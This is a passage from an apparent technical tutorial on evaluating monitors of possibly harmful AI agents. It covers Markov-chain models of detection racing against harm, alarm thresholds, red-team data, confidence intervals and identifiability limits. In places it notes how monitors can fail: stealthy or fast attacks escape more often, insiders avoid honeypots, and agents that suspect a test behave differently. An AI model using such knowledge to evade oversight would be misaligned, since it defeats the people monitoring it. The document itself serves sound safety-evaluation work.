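$$T=\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&0.4&0&0\\0&-0.6&0.4&0\\0&0&-0.6&0.4\\0&0&0&-0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0.2&0\\0.2&0\\0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

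The columns of $D$ stand for "stopped in time" and "harm done". The expected times in the four stages are 1.67, 1.11, 0.74 and 0.49 hours, or 4.01 hours in total. Multiplying the total by 0.2 gives a catch probability of 80.2%. Only the last stage leads to harm, so the probability of harm is 0.49 × 0.4, or 19.8%. After 8 hours, monitoring has stopped 73.9% of runs, 13.9% have done harm and 12.2% are undecided.

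The *cause-specific hazard* is the rate at which runs that are still undecided after $u$ hours come to ending $k$ at that moment:

$$H(u,k)=\frac{a\,e^{Tu}D_k}{a\,e^{Tu}\mathbf{1}}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability that the run is still undecided. In the example, the hazard of detection is always 0.2 per hour. The hazard of harm is 0.003 after one hour, 0.084 after five and 0.18 after ten, and it exceeds the hazard of detection after about eleven and a half hours. A run that is still undecided after that is more likely to do harm in the next few minutes than to be caught.

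Qiao and colleagues also give the mean time to each ending $k$ as $a\,T^{-2}D_k$ divided by the probability of that ending. In the example, the runs that do harm take 6.7 hours on average. Unmonitored runs would take 10 hours on average, but the monitor stops many of the slow ones before they do harm. Evaluators who time only the completed attacks in monitored runs would therefore overestimate the agent's speed.

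### Equal means, different catch probabilities

This example has the same mean delays as the two-rate formula, 5 hours to detection and 10 hours to harm, but the catch probability rises from 66.7% to 80.2%. Other delay distributions change it much more. The table below uses the same two means throughout. In the "mixed" attacks, harm takes 1 hour on average in half of the runs and 19 hours in the other half. In the "busy queue", 80% of detections take 1 hour on average and 20% take 21 hours. Delays within each of these groups are exponential.

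| Detection | Mixed attacks | Exponential harm | Harm in four stages | Harm at exactly 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy queue | 63.2% | 79.2% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Exponential | 47.9% | 66.7% | 80.2% | 86.5% |
| Exactly 5 hours | 38.8% | 60.7% | 85.7% | 100% |

So mean delays alone don't determine the catch probability, which here ranges from 38.8% to 100%.

In every row, the monitor catches more attacks when the time to harm varies less. With exponential detection, an attack that takes exactly 10 hours escapes 13.5% of the time. If half of the attacks took 5 hours and half took 15, the short ones would escape 36.8% of the time and the long ones 5.0%, for an average of 20.9%. The average is higher because the monitor would miss many more of the short attacks but catch only a few more of the long ones, most of which it would have caught even at 10 hours.

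Making the detection delay less variable can raise or lower the catch probability. When the time to harm is exponential, replacing an exponential detection delay with one of exactly 5 hours lowers the catch probability from 66.7% to 60.7%, because harm often occurs in the first 5 hours, before the monitor can prevent it. When harm takes four stages, the same change raises the catch probability from 80.2% to 85.7%, because harm rarely occurs that early and the main risk is a very long detection delay.

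The busy queue does well for a similar reason, since four fifths of its detections are quick. But its overall chance of stopping a run in time is an average of two very different cases. Against exponential harm, the chance is 91% if the run meets the fast part of the queue and 32% if it meets the slow part.

The delay from scheduled reviews is less variable than an exponential delay but more variable than a fixed one. Suppose someone reviews the logs every 10 hours and a harmful run starts at a random point in the cycle. The wait for the next review is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 hours, with a mean of 5. If the time to harm is exponential with a mean of 10 hours, the catch probability is 63.2%. If the reviews instead happened at random moments, still 10 hours apart on average, the catch probability would fall to 50%. The mean wait would be 10 hours, because a run is more likely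 to start in a long gap between reviews than in a short one.

Modellers often represent a non-exponential delay in a chain by a phase-type distribution with the same mean and *squared coefficient of variation*, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is 1 for an exponential delay, $1/m$ for an Erlang delay with $m$ phases and 0 for a fixed delay. *Dynamic Appointment Scheduling* (2021) uses this method and cites earlier work in which the resulting error was negligible.

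In a race between review and harm, the approximation error is small but not always negligible. The wait for a scheduled review has a squared coefficient of variation of 1/3, so a three-phase Erlang distribution can match its mean and variance. This approximation gives a catch probability of 63.0% against exponential harm, where the correct figure is 63.2%, and 82.1% against four-stage harm, where the correct figure is 80.5%.

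Evaluators will seldom know the shape of the harm delay distribution well. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that realistic data on the timing of attack steps are hard to get and that attackers are unpredictable. They see their method as most useful for answering "what if" questions about how sensitive a system is to the timing of each step. The table above can be used in the same way, and a monitor that performs well in only one of its columns gives little reason for confidence.

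### Alarms that need repeated evidence

Phases can also represent how many suspicious actions the monitor has seen. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first one will flag many honest users, so operators may prefer to wait for a second or third. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for employees who might misuse their access to systems such as a power grid. The detector consists of *honeypots*, decoy files or controls that nobody needs for normal work. An honest employee may still stumble on one, so a single visit is weak evidence of misuse.

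In their continuous-time chain, each visit to a honeypot moves the employee one phase closer to the alarm, which sounds on the $K$th visit. Malicious and honest employees go through the same phases at different rates. With $n$ honeypots and $K=2$, the first visit comes at rate $n\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of first visits to any one honeypot. The second comes at rate $(n-1)\lambda+\lambda'$, where $\lambda'$ is the rate of returning to the honeypot already visited. For $K=3$, the model needs two phases for "two visits so far", because the rate of the third visit depends on whether the first two were to the same honeypot.

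The numbers are illustrative. Honest employees make first visits at a rate of 0.1 to 0.3 per honeypot per unit of time, rarely return, and never visit the same honeypot three times. Malicious employees make first visits at a rate of 0.5 to 2 and return often. In a model with four honeypots and two units of time, an alarm at the second visit flags 17% of honest employees if their rate is 0.1 and 42% if it is 0.2. It catches 95.9% of malicious employees at a rate of 0.5 and 99.9% at a rate of 1.

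Mehrani and colleagues then compare thresholds, requiring each to catch at least 99% of malicious employees with up to ten honeypots and two, four or six units of time. At the lowest visit rates for both groups, raising an alarm at the first visit flags at least 63% of honest employees. Waiting for the second visit lowers this to 28%. Waiting for the third lowers it to 16% if malicious employees are slow to make a third visit, and to 6% if they are quick.

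A higher threshold can produce more false alarms, because it may take more honeypots or more time to reach the same 99%. When the first-visit rates are 0.3 for honest employees and 1 for malicious ones, an alarm at the second visit flags 14% of honest employees in the model, and an alarm at the third flags 22%. Some combinations of rates give poor results at any threshold. When the two groups' rates are 0.3 and 0.5, the best design with an alarm at the second visit still flags 74% of honest employees.

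The best alarm threshold depends on how bad a false accusation is relative to leaving the malicious employee undetected. This comparison assumes one malicious employee among five and drops the 99% requirement. If a false accusation counts ten times as much as one unit of time with the malicious employee undetected, waiting for the second visit lowers the expected loss by a median of 74% compared with raising an alarm at the first. Waiting for the third lowers it by 81% or 88%, depending on how quickly third visits come. If a unit of undetected time counts ten times as much as a false accusation, raising an alarm at the first visit gives the lowest expected loss in six of nine combinations of rates.

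These results depend on malicious employees visiting honeypots at least as often as honest ones do. A malicious employee who recognizes and avoids honeypots would visit them less often. The chain also has only one end state, detection, and harm accumulates until then. For an AI agent that could do all its harm in a single action, the chain needs harm as a second end state.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a monitor flags a suspicious action once an hour on average when the agent is on a harmful course, and once every 20 hours when it is not. An alarm ends the run, and harm takes 10 hours on average.

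| Flags needed for an alarm | False alarm in an honest 10-hour session | Catch probability, exponential harm | Catch probability, four-stage harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.3% | 90.9% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 82.6% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 75.1% | 94.0% |

Waiting for the third flag lowers the catch probability by 16 percentage points if harm occurs at a constant rate, but by only 5 points if it has to pass through four stages. The operators therefore need to know something about how the harm unfolds before they can set the threshold. The table's figures also depend on flags arriving independently. In practice, a monitor that misses one suspicious action will probably miss others of the same kind, so waiting for more evidence lowers the catch probability by more than the table shows.

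### What phases cannot represent

No finite number of phases gives an exactly fixed delay. Aldous and Shepp, in *The least variable phase type distribution is Erlang* (1987), proved that a delay with $m$ phases has a squared coefficient of variation of at least $1/m$, and that the Erlang distribution reaches this limit. Adding loops or detours to the chain without adding phases therefore cannot reduce the variation below $1/m$.

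The error from approximating a fixed delay with phases depends on the other delay. If detection takes exactly 5 hours and the time to harm is exponential with a mean of 10 hours, the true catch probability is 60.7%. Using four phases for detection gives 62.4% and using ten gives 61.4%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if harm takes exactly 10 hours, detection always comes first and the true catch probability is 100%. A chain with ten phases for each delay gives only 93.5%, even though it has 100 transient states.

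If only the detection delay is fixed, there is no need to approximate it. The catch probability is the probability that the harm has not happened by the end of that delay, which the formula for a limited time gives directly. The table of equal means uses this method for detection at exactly 5 hours.

*Matrix-exponential distributions* are a wider class that keeps similar formulas but allows matrices whose entries are not transition rates. Numerical searches had already found members of this class that are far less variable than an Erlang distribution of the same size. In *Optimization-Free Concentrated Matrix-Exponentials*, Battagliola and Peralta (2026) proved by an explicit construction that this advantage persists as the size grows. Their construction improves on the Erlang limit only at sizes of about 7,260 and above, so it is of little use for a small model of monitoring. When the entries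 are not transition rates, the model also no longer describes an agent moving from one phase to the next.

Even in an ordinary phase-type model, that picture may not match the real process. Slud and Suntornchost distinguish chains with observable states from chains with hidden states, where the data show only how long the process took. Hidden phases sometimes turn out to be real. In 1954, Peter Armitage and Richard Doll explained why cancer becomes more common with age by supposing that cells pass through several stages, and geneticists later found mutations that fit such stages well. But the three phases used to approximate a scheduled review don't correspond to anything the reviewer does.

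Slud and Suntornchost find that only the simplest arrangements of phases can be estimated reliably in practice, even from rather large datasets. Qiao and colleagues note that different chains can also produce exactly the same times and endings. A chain with hidden phases may therefore predict the catch probability well but be useless for deciding where to add detection, because "the second phase" may not be anything an agent does or a monitor could watch. To make that decision, evaluators need phases that are stages they can recognize in the records of a run.

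## Estimating transition rates from red-team data

If the records of a test run show which stage the agent was in at every step, evaluators can fit the chain mostly by counting. They choose the states, label every step of every run, count the moves from each state to each other state, and divide each count by the number of steps observed in the starting state. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated their five-state chain this way from 2,375 transitions in 285 runs.

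Evaluators should write down the states before the tests begin. Once they know the results, they can shift the line between preparation and execution until the monitor looks good, perhaps without meaning to. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies how much testing it takes to show that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task, and its guarantee covers only stages and test counts that the evaluators fix in advance. Whoever labels the steps should also not know how the run ended, because a person who knows that it ended in harm will tend to see execution starting earlier.

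*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses a clustering algorithm to form states like "plan", "tool call" and "retry" from features such as the type of tool and the error code. These states work for a study of whether agents finish their tasks. In a study of monitoring, people have to decide what counts as preparing an attack, because an agent that is preparing one may also plan, call tools and retry.

Suppose a red team plays a harmful agent in 60 runs. Every run starts in preparation and continues until the monitor stops it or the harm happens. The evaluators label the steps and get these invented counts:

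| Stage | Steps | Stayed | Moved to execution | Stopped in time | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 200 | 140 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Execution | 80 | 40 | – | 24 | 16 |

Dividing the counts in each row by that row's total number of steps gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for preparation and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for execution. These match the probabilities in the two-stage example, so the estimated catch probability is again 73.3%.

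### The same answer as the raw catch rate

The monitor stopped 20 runs in preparation and 24 in execution, or 44 of 60, which is also 73.3%. The two figures agree exactly, and they always will if all runs start in the same state and all of them finish. The reason is a balance that Qiao and colleagues use in their own estimates: runs leave each state exactly as often as they enter it, counting the start of a run as an entry. As a result, the fitted chain's expected number of steps in each stage equals the average in the data, 200/60 for preparation and 80/60 for execution. Multiplying by the estimated chances of a catch gives

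$$\frac{200}{60}\times\frac{20}{200}+\frac{80}{60}\times\frac{24}{80}=\frac{20+24}{60}=\frac{44}{60}$$

The numbers of steps cancel, and would do so even if someone had divided the steps between the two stages at random, as long as the calculation used the observed mix of starting states. So the agreement is not evidence that the states are well chosen. For this one question, the evaluators could have counted the catches without using the chain.

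The estimated catch rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 60 runs, 44 of which were caught. The usual textbook formula, based on the normal distribution, gives a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.85. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations and found them too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 data points, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which corrects the textbook formula, or a Bayesian interval that starts with every catch rate equally likely. For 44 out of 60, both run from about 0.61 to 0.83. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side of the estimate would take about 300 runs.

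### Intervals for the chain

Evaluators also need an interval for anything else they compute from the chain, which requires knowing how uncertain each transition probability is. *Estimating Discrete Markov Models From Various Incomplete Data Schemes* (2010) describes the standard Bayesian method, which treats each row of the table separately. It represents uncertainty about a row by a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of numbers that add up to one. The distribution has one parameter for each possible move, and evaluators update it by adding each move's observed count to its parameter.

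If all the parameters start at 1, the updated parameters for the preparation row are 141 for staying, 41 for moving on and 21 for a catch. The 95% interval for the chance of a catch per step is then about 7% to 15% in preparation and 21% to 40% in execution. To get an interval for the overall catch probability, the evaluators draw both rows from their distributions many times and solve the chain for each draw. The middle 95% of the results lie between about 0.62 and 0.83.

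The alternative is to resample the data. The evaluators draw 60 runs with replacement from the original 60, recount the transitions, solve the chain, and repeat this thousands of times. They have to draw whole runs because the steps of a run share an agent, a task and a plan of attack. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses both methods on simulated runs and finds that the results usually agree closely. The typical interval for a transition probability was about 11 percentage points wide with the Dirichlet method and 10 with resampling, but some intervals for rarely visited states were more than 30 points wide.

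Neither method helps if the runs are not independent. Suppose the red team wrote six attack scripts and ran each ten times. Runs of the same script will tend to end the same way, and if the correlation between them is 0.2, the 60 runs contain about as much information as 21 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 0.52 to 0.87. The evaluators could resample scripts instead of runs, but six scripts are too few for that to be reliable. Bowyer and colleagues show that the standard correction for clustered data also fails when the sample is small. Adding new scripts would help more than running the same six again.

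### What the chain adds

Operators can also use the fitted chain to estimate the catch probability for other time limits, such as 52.8% for five-step sessions. They could get a rough figure by counting how many of the 60 test runs the monitor stopped within five steps, but the chain's estimate uses data from all 280 steps and is usually more precise. The chain can also give estimates for sessions longer than any of the test runs, where operators have no runs to count. In both cases, the chain's estimates depend on the Markov property, which evaluators can test separately.

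The chain also reduces the testing needed when only one stage changes. Suppose developers improve the monitor for execution, and it catches the agent in 32 of 40 new tests that begin in that stage. The evaluators can keep their counts for preparation and estimate the new catch probability as 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.8, or 86.7%. They would need new tests of preparation only if the new monitor changes how the agent prepares.

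Unfinished runs are easy to include. If the evaluators had stopped every test after five steps, about 18 of the 60 runs would have had no outcome, but the records would still contain about 217 of the 280 steps. Dividing the observed moves by the observed steps would give the same transition probabilities, apart from chance differences. The last state of an unfinished run doesn't count as a step, because nobody saw what the agent did next. Dropping the unfinished runs would raise the estimate to 76.0%, as in the earlier example of short tests.

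This works only if the reason for ending a test is unrelated to what was about to happen. A step limit set in advance meets that condition. But suppose a supervisor halts eight of the 16 harmful runs just before the harm, and the evaluators record them as unfinished. The data for execution then contain 24 catches and eight cases of harm, and the estimated catch probability rises to 83.3%. If no such supervisor will be present when the agent is in use, that estimate is ten percentage points too high.

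### Tests that start midway

Only 40 of the 60 runs reached execution, so the data are most limited for the stage where harm happens. Evaluators can collect more data on this stage by starting the agent in execution with the access it would have gained during preparation. Suppose they run 60 such tests and the monitor stops 36 of them, the same share as before. Adding these to the original data narrows the 95% interval for the catch probability to about 0.65 to 0.81. Another 60 full runs would have narrowed it by about the same amount, but they would have taken 280 steps on average instead of 120. The saving is smaller if building a convincing midway state takes a lot of work.

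To combine the two sets of tests, we have to assume that an agent placed in a state behaves like one that got there itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version of this the transport assumption. Their evaluators test a dangerous task one milestone at a time, starting the agent from a prepared state each time. The results carry over to real use only if, whatever the agent has done before, its chance of passing each milestone is no higher in real use than in the tests. They point out that the tests don't check this.

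Agents that reach execution are not a random sample of all agents, so a transition rate averaged over all agents can give the wrong catch probability. Suppose half of the red team's attacks are stealthy and half are clumsy. Stealthy attacks get through preparation with probability 5/6 and through execution with probability 0.6, compared with 1/2 and 0.2 for clumsy attacks. Testing each stage separately with an equal mix of attacks would show two thirds getting through preparation and 40% getting through execution, which gives the same 73.3% catch probability as before. The true figure is 70.0%, because most attacks that survive preparation are stealthy, and 45% of the attacks that reach execution this way end in harm.

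Evaluators can look for this by comparing the two kinds of test. In the example, the monitor stopped 24 of the 40 runs that reached execution unaided and 36 of the 60 that started there, which is 60% in both cases. But the comparison is weak because, with so few runs, the two rates would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### Harm that never appeared in the tests

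In the 200 steps of preparation, the agent never moved to harm without passing through execution first. The estimated probability of such a move is therefore zero, but the true probability could be higher. If it were 1.5% per step, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such move in 200 steps.

The *rule of three* gives an upper 95% limit of about $3/n$ for the probability of an event that has not occurred in $n$ independent trials. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that one must also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same applies to red-team tests. If the evaluators check only whether the agent copied the target database, they won't notice a password that it leaked while preparing to do so.

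If direct harm has a 1.5% chance per step, and the chance of staying in preparation falls by the same amount, the catch probability drops from 73.3% to 69.8%. Dividing preparation into finer steps, 400 in total, wouldn't improve this, because it would halve the limit to 0.75% per step but double the number of steps per run in which the harm could happen. The limit depends on the number of runs, because direct harm happened in none of the 60 runs and so could still happen in up to about 5% of runs.

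The number of tests needed to rule out a harm rate grows quickly as the rate gets smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that rejecting a harm rate of 1% at the usual 95% confidence level takes 299 tests without harm. By the same formula, rejecting a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Smaller samples provide little evidence about rare harm. For example, suppose an evaluator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. After 520 harmless responses, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

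Kaur also shows how evaluators can learn more from fewer tests. In one illustration, a red team's campaign would succeed with 90% probability against an unsafe system and 10% against a safe one. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need roughly 4,400 harmless responses to provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. This is a reason to have part of the red team try to move the chain directly from preparation to harm, instead of waiting to see whether that transition happens by itself.

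The probability of a harm is easier to bound when the harm requires several rare successes in a row. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four milestones and an agent that fails all ten tests at each. If the agent has to start over after every failure and their transport assumption holds, then with 97.5% confidence it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent instead keeps the milestones it has passed, the same 40 failures support that bound for only ten attempts.

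All of these calculations need the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which includes an audit of AI developers' published evaluations, notes that a reported 0% does not show that nothing happened if the report gives neither the number of tests nor its rounding rule. For example, one harmful run in 250 also rounds to 0%.

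### What smoothing does to empty cells

*Smoothing* replaces the zeros with small positive numbers, so that no plausible move is treated as impossible. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds one imaginary transition to every cell of the table before dividing by the row totals. In the 60-run data, each row has four cells, one for each stage and each end state, so smoothing adds four transitions to each row. The chance of direct harm becomes 1 in 204, or 0.5% per step. Smoothing also adds a small chance of returning from execution to preparation. The estimated catch probability falls to 72.3%.

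With a starting parameter of 1 for each of the four cells, the Dirichlet distribution gives an average probability of 0.5% for direct harm and about a 5% chance that the true probability is above 1.5%. The 0.5% is an assumption that the data have not contradicted, and it is well below the 1.5% that they leave possible. Resampling the runs can't provide such an upper limit, because a move that is missing from all 60 runs will be missing from every resample.

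Smoothing matters much more in a detailed chain. In the earlier chain with 12 transient states, adding one to each of the 14 cells in every row creates 168 imaginary transitions, compared with only 280 real ones from the red team's 60 runs. Since the imaginary transitions lead to "stopped in time" and "harm done" equally often, they pull the catch probability towards 50%. In a state that the runs visited five times, the chance of harm is estimated at 5% or more per step even if none of the five steps led to harm.

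Some moves are impossible by definition, and evaluators should leave those cells at zero. If the harm is deleting a database and execution begins with the first delete command, the agent cannot go from preparation to harm without passing through execution. Deciding this before the tests prevents evaluators from calling a move impossible just because it didn't occur in them.

### Tests that end at the alarm

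Most monitoring tests end when the monitor stops the agent, so the records show when the alarm came but not how long the agent would have needed to do harm. When a run ends in harm instead, the time to an alarm is unknown. The missing times don't change the tested monitor's catch rate of 44 out of 60, but they are needed to estimate what would happen with a slower response or no monitor.

Statisticians call this the identifiability problem of competing risks. David Cox described it for two risks, and Tsiatis (1975) proved it for any number in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. Even if we know exactly how often, and when, each ending comes first, infinitely many joint distributions of the underlying times fit those facts, and in one of them the times are independent. A model that assumes independence can therefore always fit the data perfectly, and Tsiatis warns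 that a good fit does not confirm that the times are independent.

In his example, two causes of death are not independent. If one of them were the only cause, 61% of individuals would survive to age 5, but an analyst who assumed independence would calculate 17%, even with error-free data.

Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, describes a case that fits the two-rate model. Suppose that in the tests, detection ends runs at a rate of 0.2 per hour and harm ends them at 0.1 per hour. If the time to harm without a monitor is also exponential, its rate could be anything from 0.1 to just under 0.3 per hour, so the mean time could be anywhere from just over 3 hours to 10 hours. Assuming that the times to detection and harm are independent gives 10 hours, the most optimistic value. Without the exponential assumption, the data show only that between 26% and 78% of unmonitored runs would do harm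 within five hours.

The difference matters if the alarm and the stop are an hour apart. If the times are independent, the catch probability falls only from 66.7% to 60.3%. But if the monitor reacts to signs that harm is imminent, and always raises its alarm moments before the agent would have acted, an hour's delay would make nearly every stop come too late. Tests that end at the alarm would produce the same records in both cases.

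Lindqvist discusses the same problem in maintenance. A crew that replaces a part because it is making a strange noise has probably acted shortly before the part would have failed, so the times of repair and failure are related. One solution is to assume that the crew's chance of noticing the problem doesn't depend on when the part would have failed, which makes the failures that do occur a fair sample of all failure times. This assumption is hard to believe for AI monitoring, since a slow attack usually gives the monitor more chances to notice it.

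Adding waiting states for the response to a chain requires an assumption about the missing times. The catch probability of 59.2% in the earlier example depends on the assumption that agents continue at the same pace after an alarm. If the agents that trigger alarms move twice as fast from then on, the catch probability is 49.0%.

Analysts can still treat a catch like any other interruption when they estimate the rate of harm under the present monitor. But as *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* explains, the result does not tell them what would happen if they removed the competing event. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which analysts can use measured differences between cases, such as the type of task, to recover the underlying distributions. Those conditions apply to particular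 families of models, so analysts have to assume that they have chosen the right family.

A better solution is to collect the missing times. In a sandbox, where the harm is only simulated, evaluators can record the alarm silently and let the agent carry on. Suppose they do this in all 60 runs. The alarm is timely in 44 of them, and in 14 of those 44 the harm follows within two steps of the alarm. A response that takes two steps would then have prevented the harm in the other 30, or 50% of all runs. The evaluators can repeat this count for any other response time without assuming independence.

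Silent alarms don't show how an agent would react when responders start to revoke its access. An agent that suspects a test may also behave differently throughout.

### When only the ending and the time are known

Sometimes the records contain only how each run ended and when. Evaluators can then no longer count moves between stages, but they can still fit a chain with hidden phases. Qiao and colleagues do so with the *expectation-maximization algorithm*, which alternates between estimating the missing counts and estimating the rates:

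1. Start with a guess at all the rates.
2. For each run, use the current rates to work out how much time it probably spent in each phase and which moves it probably made, given its ending and its length.
3. Add up these expected times and moves over all runs, and divide moves by time to get new rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the fit stops improving.

For example, suppose the two-stage chain runs in continuous time, with the same numbers as rates per hour. If the monitor stops a run after one hour, there is a 65% chance that the agent was still in preparation, so the algorithm counts the run as 0.65 of a catch in preparation and 0.35 of a catch in execution. For a run stopped after ten hours, the shares are 0.28 and 0.72.

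Unfinished runs go through the same steps, but the algorithm also has to spread each one over its possible endings. Qiao and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which 54% of the cases were unfinished, and their estimate of the mean time to an ending was within 2.3% of the truth. Discarding the unfinished cases made this estimate 74% too low. Treating the end of observation as a real ending made it 53% too low and shifted the probabilities of the endings by up to 30 percentage points.

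Ending probabilities are easier to estimate than mean times. In another simulation, with four phases and three endings, the average error from 200 complete records was 3.4 percentage points for the worst-estimated ending probability and 19% for the worst-estimated mean time. With 5,000 records, the errors were 0.9 percentage points and 7%.

Each round of the algorithm fits the data at least as well as the one before, but it can settle on a solution that is not the best. If the phases start out identical, they stay identical. Qiao and colleagues therefore tried many starting points when they applied the algorithm to the records of 650 intensive-care patients, who either left the unit alive or died in hospital. Their preprint still marks some of its convergence results as needing to be rerun.

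More runs or a better algorithm won't identify the hidden phases. The two chains below produce exactly the same endings at the same times, even though the first, the two-stage example, has slow preparation and fast execution, and the second has fast preparation and slow execution.

| | Slow preparation | Fast preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Catches per hour in preparation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moves to execution per hour | 0.2 | 0.4 |
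| Catches per hour in execution | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Harm per hour in execution | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Runs stopped during preparation | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Catch probability | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| With 0.1 per hour more detection in preparation | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| With 0.1 per hour more detection in execution | 77.8% | 80.0% |

Both chains give the right catch probability for every time limit. But extra detection helps more during preparation if preparation is slow, and more during execution if preparation is fast. The operators could not determine which chain is right even from a million records of how long runs lasted and how they ended. They probably could from a few dozen runs with labelled stages, because preparation lasts 3.3 hours on average in one chain and 2 hours in the other.

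## Testing whether the Markov assumption holds

When the stages of a run are labelled, evaluators can also test the Markov property, which is that a run's next state depends only on its current state. They can't test it with the overall catch rate, because a fitted chain reproduces that rate exactly even if the stages are meaningless.

Separately from the Markov assumption, the chains so far assume that the probabilities stay the same from the first step to the last. *Bootstrapping complex time‐to‐event data without individual patient data* defines a Markov model in which the rates may change with time, as long as they don't depend on the rest of the run's history.

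Either assumption can fail without any strategy on the agent's part. There are four common causes:

| Cause | Example | Sign in the records | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer memory | An agent works differently after the monitor blocks a command | The odds of the next move depend on earlier states | Add the relevant history to the state |
| Changing rates | Reviewers go home in the evening | The odds depend on the step number or on the time spent in a stage | Let the probabilities vary with time |
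| Hidden states | An agent has found a password, but the log doesn't show it | The odds still depend on the past after several earlier steps are taken into account | Fit a model with hidden states |
| Mixed runs | Some attack scripts are quiet and others noisy | Runs of the same script tend to end the same way | Fit a separate chain to each kind |

Changing rates are easy to include if they depend only on the time since the run began. Suppose that in the two-stage example the chance of detection halves after the fifth step because the reviewers have gone home, and the agent stays in its current stage more often as a result. Evaluators can use one table of probabilities for the first five steps and another for the rest, which gives a catch probability of 67.8%. A chain fitted only to five-step daytime tests would have given 73.3%.

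If the odds of moving to another stage depend on how long the agent has been in its current one, the usual fix is a *semi-Markov model*, in which the time spent in each stage can follow any distribution. Splitting the stage into phases has nearly the same effect.

A *hidden Markov model* combines a chain of unobserved states with a probability for each visible action in each state. It can represent an agent that has found a password but not yet used it. However, it can be as hard to estimate as the hidden phases of the previous section, so logging the missing fact is better where possible.

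### Why a mixture looks like a falling rate

In the earlier example of an equal mix of quiet and noisy runs, the chance of a catch per step of preparation was 2% for quiet runs and 18% for noisy ones. Allowing for the 20% chance of moving on to execution, a quiet run stays in preparation with probability 0.78 per step and a noisy one with probability 0.62. Among the runs still in preparation, the chance of a catch at step $t$ is

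$$h(t)=\frac{0.02\times0.78^{\,t-1}+0.18\times0.62^{\,t-1}}{0.78^{\,t-1}+0.62^{\,t-1}}$$

The pooled chance of detection is 10.0% at the first step, 9.1% at the second, 5.9% at the sixth and 3.5% at the eleventh. Each run's own chance stays constant, but the noisy runs leave sooner, so by the eleventh step 91% of those remaining are quiet. An evaluator who saw only the pooled figures might conclude that the monitor gets worse over time, or that agents learn to hide.

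The same thing happens with any mixture of constant rates. In continuous time, with one kind of ending, the pooled rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates among the runs still going. A variance can't be negative, so the pooled rate never rises.

Running each script more than once can distinguish a mixture of scripts from a real decline in the chance of a catch. Suppose the red team runs every script twice, and the two runs are independent apart from sharing a script. With the quiet and noisy scripts, the monitor stops both runs during preparation in 11.6% of pairs. If the scripts were all alike and the chance of a catch really fell, it would stop both in only 8.0%.

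When the evaluators know which runs are quiet, they can fit one chain to those runs and another to the rest, then average the results. When they don't know, they can use a *frailty model*, which gives every run its own unobserved multiplier on a shared hazard. But as *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) points out, a multiplier can't represent differences in timing. If some agents attack immediately and others wait, the evaluators need separate chains.

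### Comparing runs with different pasts

The most direct test is to compare runs in the same state and check whether their histories affect what happens next. Medical statisticians do this by including a patient's history in the model of each transition. *Cost-effectiveness Analysis in R Using a Multi-state Modeling Survival Analysis Framework* found evidence against the Markov property this way and switched to a semi-Markov model.

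A convenient piece of history to test is the time at which the run entered its current state. The hazard ratio for entry time depends on the unit, so a ratio close to 1 can still reflect a large effect. In an example from *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events*, the ratio was close to 1 per day of later entry but 1.785 per year, meaning that entering a year later was associated with a 79% higher rate of the next event.

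Evaluators could split the 40 red-team runs that reached execution into the 20 that got there first and the 20 that got there last. If the Markov property holds and the rates are constant, the monitor should stop about the same share of each group. With so few runs, though, the shares would have to differ by about 30 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

A *landmark test* compares runs by the state they were in at a chosen earlier moment. For example, among the runs in execution at step 8, evaluators could compare those that were still preparing at step 5 with those that were already executing. *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* uses this idea to test each kind of move separately. Its estimator keeps the ordinary Markov estimate for the moves that pass and uses only the runs with the relevant past for those that fail. This discards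 less data than dropping the assumption for every move.

Evaluators can also compare the fitted chain with a *second-order* chain, in which the next move depends on the last two states instead of one. Suppose the 80 execution steps in the 60-run data divide as follows:

| Step in execution | Steps | Stayed | Stopped in time | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (previous state: preparation) | 40 | 22 | 16 | 2 |
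| Later (previous state: execution) | 40 | 18 | 8 | 14 |

The harm rarely happens on the first step, so the previous state matters. A second-order chain will always fit at least as well as a first-order one because it has more parameters. The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) corrects for this by charging for each of them:

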